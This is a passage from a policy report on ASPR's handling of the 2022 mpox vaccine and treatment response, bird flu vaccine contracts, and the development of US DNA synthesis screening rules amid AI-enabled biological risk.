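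The misjudgement was partly excusable because the manufacturer, Bavarian Nordic, was also unconcerned. One of its executives said in June that it could "easily supply the global market" (Medical Xpress, 2022). By August the company was no longer sure and was looking for an American contractor (Fortune, 2022). ASPR then required it to have 2.5 million of the vials filled in the United States, and paid $11 million towards staff and supplies at a plant in Grand Rapids, Michigan.

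The late bulk order probably contributed less to the summer's shortage than the attention it received would suggest. Filling vials with bulk vaccine takes months, so an order on 20 May might have moved some deliveries up to late summer, but American cases peaked in early August. The 800,000 vials awaiting approval already existed and would have tripled the available supply in June.

### From the stockpile to the clinic

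KFF Health News reported that by 6 July the government had sent out only enough vaccine for 41,520 people, across 42 states, cities and other jurisdictions. New York City started with 1,000 doses and then received nothing for nearly two weeks. ASPR divided the supply by case numbers and at-risk population, and health departments had to show that they were using the doses they had before they could get more.

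The stockpile's delivery system, which suited hurricanes and terrorist attacks, took the vaccine to five sites in each jurisdiction, and local officials had to distribute it from there. H-CORE had a far larger network for COVID-19, but O'Connell said ASPR's lawyers and budget staff had advised that its contract, paid for with COVID-19 money, could not cover mpox. Collins, who sat on the committee that controls such spending, did not recall the administration asking to use leftover COVID-19 money for mpox. O'Connell offered to discuss it. By then, ASPR had used its ordinary budget to hire a second distributor, after a delay that O'Connell acknowledged.

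She also moved states from the ordering system they knew from COVID-19 vaccination to one that handled both vaccines and treatments. The change was a sound long-term choice, but exhausted health departments had to adopt it in the middle of an outbreak. A Texas official complained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Delivery issues curb monkeypox vaccine supply* that shipments "just showed up with no notice". Patty Murray, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, said that some shipments had gone to the wrong state and others had spoiled.

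### Five doses from one vial

On 9 August FDA authorised injecting adults with 0.1 millilitres of JYNNEOS into the skin, where immune cells are more plentiful, instead of the standard 0.5 millilitres under the skin. One vial could therefore supply five doses.

FDA relied on a 2015 trial in which a fifth of the usual dose, given this way, produced a similar immune response. Recipients had more redness, itching and swelling but less pain. The trial measured antibodies, not protection from mpox, and FDA Commissioner Robert Califf told senators that nobody yet had clinical data on how well the vaccine worked.

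Later studies mostly supported the decision. In *Estimated Effectiveness of JYNNEOS Vaccine in Preventing Mpox*, Dalton, Diallo, Chard and colleagues (2023) compared American mpox patients with similar people who did not have the disease. They estimated that two doses cut the risk by 80% when injected into the skin and by 89% when injected under it. The margins of error were wide and overlapped, so the difference may not be real. In *Vaccine Effectiveness of JYNNEOS against Mpox Disease in the United States*, Deputy, Deckert, Chard and colleagues (2023) used health records to estimate that two doses cut the risk by 66% overall.

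Even if the smaller dose was somewhat less effective, it could protect far more people with the same supply. A thousand vials could fully vaccinate 500 people at the original dose, which at 89% protection is equivalent to completely protecting 445. At the smaller dose, the same vials could vaccinate 2,500 people, which at 80% protection is equivalent to completely protecting 2,000. Even 20% protection would have been equivalent to completely protecting 500.

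That calculation assumes five doses from every vial, and clinics often got fewer. Burr complained that ASPR had immediately cut states' allocations as if they would always get five. A state that needed 1,000 doses would receive 200 vials, and at four doses a vial it would be 200 doses short. ASPR also did not send the special needles and syringes, although states were used to receiving them with COVID-19 vaccine. The switch was right, but ASPR could have allowed for some waste while nurses learned the technique.

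Cases were already peaking when FDA acted, so its action alone did not reverse the outbreak. Earlier vaccination and changes in sexual behaviour more likely caused the first decline.

### Treatment with TPOXX

The antiviral TPOXX (tecovirimat) was never in short supply during the mpox outbreak. The stockpile held more than 1.7 million courses when the outbreak began, and ASPR had distributed about 37,000 by mid-September. Doctors had trouble prescribing it because FDA had approved it only for smallpox. They had to register with CDC and complete several forms for each patient, until CDC and FDA cut the paperwork to two forms totalling six pages.

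Advocates and senators saw this as needless obstruction of a drug the country had plenty of. Califf replied that the drug might not work. FDA had approved TPOXX based on animal studies, because nobody could ethically test a smallpox drug on people. Mpox patients could join a proper trial, but making the drug freely available would have made one harder to run. Califf also warned that careless use could produce resistant virus.

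The trial results supported his view. In August 2024 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that TPOXX had not shortened the illness in a trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Deaths were below the country's usual rate with or without the drug, probably because every patient received good hospital care. That December NIH reported no benefit for healing or pain in an international trial covering the milder form of the virus that caused the 2022 outbreak. The paperwork had taken up patients' time and worried them, but it probably had not kept them from an effective treatment.

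### Who was responsible for what

Burr called the response "a catastrophic failure" and blamed leadership rather than a lack of authority or money. Murray was less harsh but thought the stumbles inexcusable because tests, treatments and vaccines already existed. O'Connell emphasised that the first orders had been placed early, and said the stockpile's budget had been nearly flat for years while its duties grew.

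ASPR controlled vaccine orders, shipments, allocations and the ordering system, and was largely responsible for the delay with the bulk vaccine and the delivery problems. FDA decided when the 800,000 vials could go out and whether to allow the smaller dose. CDC was responsible for most of the advice to the public, the early testing arrangements and the TPOXX protocol. Some local officials thought CDC's first warnings were too vague about who was most at risk. CDC said it had named men who have sex with men from the start and had tried to avoid stigmatising them.

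The division of responsibilities between ASPR and CDC also caused problems. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) reports that the two agencies regularly referred local officials' questions to each other. The evidence is thin, since GAO attributes this to "several" of the 14 jurisdictions it interviewed and defines "several" as two. By comparison, "most" jurisdictions, meaning at least seven, complained about limited vaccine supply. Government Executive (2024) reported a related GAO finding that the stockpile's main guidance document dated from 2014 and did not reflect that ASPR now ran the stockpile.

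ASPR led the mpox response until early August 2022. The White House then set up its own team under an official from FEMA, with a deputy from CDC, saying that the work needed coordination above any one department. It was the second time in three years that a President had put someone other than the Assistant Secretary in charge of an epidemic response. The HHS Secretary declared a public health emergency on 4 August. Several jurisdictions told GAO that coordination improved after the new team took over, though vaccine also became easier to get just as the team arrived.

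The United States had recorded 31,277 mpox cases and 55 deaths by November 2023. GAO mainly recommended that HHS review emergencies as a department and include outside partners, because ASPR, CDC and FDA each studied only their own performance. HHS agreed.

### Bird flu

ASPR moved earlier when H5N1 bird flu spread through American dairy herds in 2024 and began infecting farm workers. In May it arranged for CSL Seqirus to fill vials with 4.8 million doses of vaccine from bulk supplies, and in October it gave three manufacturers $72 million to bring the total to about 10 million by early 2025. It did not distribute the doses during O'Connell's term because the virus was not spreading from person to person. ASPR also wanted a vaccine that manufacturers could update and produce faster, so it awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 to develop an mRNA version. HHS added about $590 million on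 17 January 2025, three days before the administration left office. The new administration cancelled the Moderna funding in May 2025, arguing that mRNA technology was under-tested, although an early trial in about 300 adults had just shown strong antibody responses. In December 2025 CEPI, O'Connell's former employer, offered up to $54 million for a late-stage trial.

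## DNA synthesis screening and AI-enabled biological risk

Biologists routinely order DNA online. They send a company a sequence, written as a string of letters, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. This speeds up research on vaccines, medical tests and crops. But because the genetic sequences of many pathogens are public, a person who wants a dangerous virus or toxin may no longer need a sample of it.

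Federal rules restrict who may hold, transfer or export listed pathogens and toxins. These rules work best when someone has to get a sample from a laboratory or from nature. If someone starts from a digital sequence instead, the company that synthesizes the DNA is a natural checkpoint, because it can check both the sequence and the customer before making the DNA.

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which O'Connell signed and HHS published on 13 October 2023, advises companies on these checks. It replaced 2010 guidance that covered only companies selling double-stranded DNA, and only sequences unique to regulated pathogens and toxins, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. HHS had started the revision in August 2020, ten months before O'Connell took office, and released a draft in April 2022.

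### Who should check what

The 2023 guidance covers all synthetic DNA and RNA, and gives different advice to four groups:

- **Providers**, the companies that make synthetic nucleic acids, should check every customer's identity and screen the sequences they order.
- **Resellers**, which buy from providers and sell to others, should do the same.
- **Users**, meaning researchers and their institutions, should tell the supplier when they knowingly order a sequence of concern. They should also check and record anyone they pass it on to.
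- **Makers of benchtop synthesisers**, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA, should sell only to legitimate customers. They should build sequence screening and user checks into the machines.

A sequence of concern is, at minimum, one whose closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin and does not also occur in an unregulated one. HHS wanted companies to expand this definition "as soon as it is practical" to include any sequence known to contribute to disease or poisoning. The official lists leave out many organisms that could do harm, and genes from those organisms can also be dangerous.

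### How a company checks an order

The guidance recommends a method called Best Match, in which software moves a fixed-length window along the ordered DNA sequence and compares each stretch with a database of known sequences. The most similar known sequence is the best match, even if the similarity is modest. The software also compares the proteins the DNA could encode, reading each of its two strands from three possible starting points.

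HHS set the screening window at 200 nucleotides (the individual letters of DNA or RNA) and recommended that companies reduce it to 50 within three years, a period that ended in October 2026. HHS used the same lengths as the minimum order size for screening.

A harmless 600-nucleotide gene from a soil bacterium contains 401 overlapping windows of 200 nucleotides. The first covers positions 1 to 200, the second covers 2 to 201, and the last covers 401 to 600. With 50-nucleotide windows, there are 551. The order passes if every window best matches the soil bacterium or something equally harmless. If any window best matches a regulated pathogen and nothing unregulated, the company should look more closely at the customer.

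The shorter window can detect a smaller piece of a dangerous gene, but it creates work beyond the 150 extra comparisons. Harmless and dangerous organisms are more likely to share a short sequence than a long one, so a company may have to sort through more ambiguous results. Best Match limits this problem by setting aside sequences that also occur in unregulated organisms.

People developing vaccines and diagnostic tests often need pieces of pathogens, so a match does not mean that the customer is dangerous. The company should ask what the order is for and look for signs of genuine research, such as a university affiliation, a biosafety officer, publications or a grant. HHS advises companies to ask for professional information and avoid intruding on customers' privacy. It also encourages them to check customers against the government's lists of people and organisations under export restrictions.

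If doubts remain, the company should refuse the order and contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. It should keep records of orders, matches, follow-up checks and the reasons for its final decision for at least three years. HHS suggests keeping them longer, for example eight years, if this is not too burdensome.

### Voluntary advice and its critics

The guidance was voluntary and set no penalty for ignoring it, though companies still had to obey existing laws on regulated pathogens and exports. Many companies were already screening. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common protocol for checking both sequences and customers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

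Public comments on the 2022 draft, collected in HHS's *Responses to Federal Register Notice, Screening Framework Guidance*, help explain the final wording. One industry commenter welcomed the move to 50 nucleotides but feared that the definition of a sequence of concern could cover anything with the slightest capacity for harm. The commenter suggested that each organisation define and document its own criteria, and the final guidance uses almost the same words. It also adopts the commenter's wording on software, which allows any method that a company judges at least as good as Best Match.

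The same commenter opposed a 20-nucleotide minimum in the draft. Laboratories order huge numbers of very short pieces for routine work, and screening them all would have cost a great deal for little extra security. The final guidance has no such minimum.

These changes made the guidance easier to follow but less uniform. Two companies could comply while flagging different orders, and no outside body would test which system was better.

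Another industry commenter thought the terms "pathogenicity" and "toxicity" were themselves the problem. A microbe that sickens one species may be harmless to others, and a major protein database had linked nearly 300,000 sequences to disease, mostly for no clear reason. The commenter wanted the government to decide which hosts to protect before anyone made a list. The final guidance refers broadly to threats to public health, agriculture, animals, plants and the environment. HHS accepted that a full database of harmful sequences might not yet exist, and encouraged industry to develop one under tight security.

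Commenters disagreed more directly about benchtop machines. A federal commenter wanted user logins and data logs to be mandatory. Another, with three decades in biosecurity and defence research, objected to the draft's call for machines to screen sequences over a secure internet connection. This commenter argued that manufacturers are slow to update the operating systems on laboratory instruments, so connecting the machines could expose a laboratory's work and the list of dangerous sequences to hackers.

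HHS recognised the security problem and dropped the explicit call for an internet connection. It also told manufacturers not to store unencrypted lists of unregulated dangerous sequences on the machines. But it still wanted machines to report flagged sequences in real time, which is hard to do without some kind of connection, and it left manufacturers to work out how to do this securely.

It is unclear how many providers had moved to 50 nucleotides by October 2026. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out goals for 2030 for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. These targets suggest that the industry had not yet reached those levels.

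### From advice to a condition of funding

Later in October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included a section on screening. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told a Senate subcommittee that November that the section would require institutions doing federally funded life science research to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed a federal screening framework.

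The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released on 29 April, built on the guidance O'Connell had signed and presented screening as a way to reduce the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". Participation was still voluntary for suppliers, but ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes buying from participating suppliers as a condition of federal research funding. Suppliers that stayed out risked losing a large group of customers.

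The weakness was that suppliers vouched for their own compliance. In *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, for example, Eurofins Genomics itself declares that it follows the framework. Such declarations may well be accurate, but buyers can learn little from them about how well the screening works.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027 and gives much of the checking to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

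The table compares the 2023 guidance with NTI's account of the new policy.

| | 2023 guidance | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Condition of federal life science funding |
| Minimum length screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 by October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who defines sequences of concern | Each company, above a set minimum | NIST |
| Who tests the screening | No outside body | NIST |
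| Benchtop machines | Should screen sequences | Must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

The new policy keeps most of the 2023 advice, including the 50-nucleotide length, the customer checks and the reporting of suspicious orders. The biggest improvement is outside testing of how well suppliers find sequences of concern. NIST will define these sequences and run the tests, which should reduce the differences between companies that HHS had accepted in 2023.

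A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and become ineligible for it for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's whole institution.

Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also welcomed the policy but expected it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety staff.

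Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but "only one of many" tools, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, both of which are ASPR responsibilities. Screening cannot stop natural outbreaks and will not stop every deliberate attack.

### What O'Connell said and what she signed

O'Connell appears to have said very little in public about AI and biological risk. Her written statement to the Senate health committee in May 2023, when she was asking for new powers, refers to "deliberate biological threats" but does not mention AI or DNA synthesis. The committee's transcript shows that neither subject came up in her answers to senators, whose questions included storms, the stockpile, and overlap between ASPR and a new health research agency. Her opening statement to the House Energy and Commerce Committee a week later did not mention either subject.

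O'Connell came closest to the subject when Senator Marshall asked whether it mattered if the COVID-19 virus had come from a laboratory. She said that knowing the source could help prevent another pandemic, but that ASPR was not investigating the question. "I am responsible for responding to it wherever it came from," she said.

Her budget requests reflected the same approach. The administration wanted $10 billion for ASPR to start developing prototype vaccines, treatments and tests for the seven families of viruses most likely to cause a pandemic. BARDA also sought $60 million for countermeasures that could work against many threats. Such products might help against an engineered virus as well as a natural one, but O'Connell did not make that argument to the senators.

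The guidance she signed five months later warns in its closing section that someone could design harmful proteins with "completely novel sequences", which a comparison with known sequences might not detect. It encourages providers to develop software that predicts what an unfamiliar protein would do. AI can help with both the design and the prediction, but the guidance does not mention it. Because several agencies shaped the text, O'Connell's signature shows that she approved the advice but is weak evidence of her personal views on AI.

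### What senators asked of ASPR

On 18 July 2023, eleven weeks after questioning O'Connell, Markey and Budd introduced two bills that addressed AI directly. One called for an assessment of the biological risks of AI, and the other for a strategy to prepare for AI-related threats to public health. Senator Markey's office (2023) said the legislation would direct the Assistant Secretary to conduct comprehensive risk assessments. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI, the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress endorsed the risk assessment bill.

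ASPR was a sensible choice for estimating the vaccines, supplies and staff an engineered outbreak would require. Judging AI models takes different expertise, as well as access to the companies that build them, so ASPR was a less obvious choice for that work.

The strategy bill did not become law in that Congress. The senators reintroduced it in February 2025, a few weeks after O'Connell left office, this time giving the task to the HHS Secretary. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), from Senator Budd's office, supported the bill by citing MIT students' finding that chatbots could help people without laboratory training develop potential pandemic viruses. The finding was a reason for concern, though someone who gets useful answers from a chatbot may still fail in the laboratory.

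### AI companies and the case for a law

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined others in an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. They argued that AI was making biological weapons easier to create, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. Life scientists and AI sceptics also supported the letter, according to an account republished by HEAL Security.

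Other organisations also see the risk growing. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, based at the Atlantic Council, made AI a priority after a public meeting in June 2026. It wants screening that can adapt as AI improves, but also more use of AI to detect outbreaks and develop countermeasures. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that the barriers to bioterrorism will fall faster as AI and biotechnology advance, and the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* judges the security risk to be as great as the medical benefits. These assessments agree that AI is making dangerous biology easier, but they do not settle how much more an attacker could do with AI than without it.

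However a person arrives at a dangerous design, they still have to turn it into physical material, and a supplier that screens orders may be able to stop them at that point. Better AI makes the quality of screening more important. Researchers have already tested screening tools with AI-designed proteins, and NTI wants NIST to include such sequences in its own tests.

The November 2026 policy covers people and institutions that receive federal life science funding, which is narrower than the general requirement the AI companies sought. It does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without that funding. Suppliers that serve both groups may decide to screen everyone, since running two systems would be awkward. Suppliers that sell only to customers without federal funding have less reason to pay for screening.

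Major American DNA suppliers support a law covering the whole market partly because, under voluntary rules, careful companies pay for screening software and staff while careless competitors can charge less and deliver sooner. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also cites bipartisan support, but warns of congressional gridlock and of companies gaining too much influence over the rules they must follow. American law cannot directly govern every foreign supplier, but Hopkins argues that making screening a condition of selling to the American market could encourage it abroad.

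Two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every provider and reseller of synthetic DNA and every manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whether or not the customer has federal funding. The Commerce Department would write the rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screening tools. NTI hopes the law will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.
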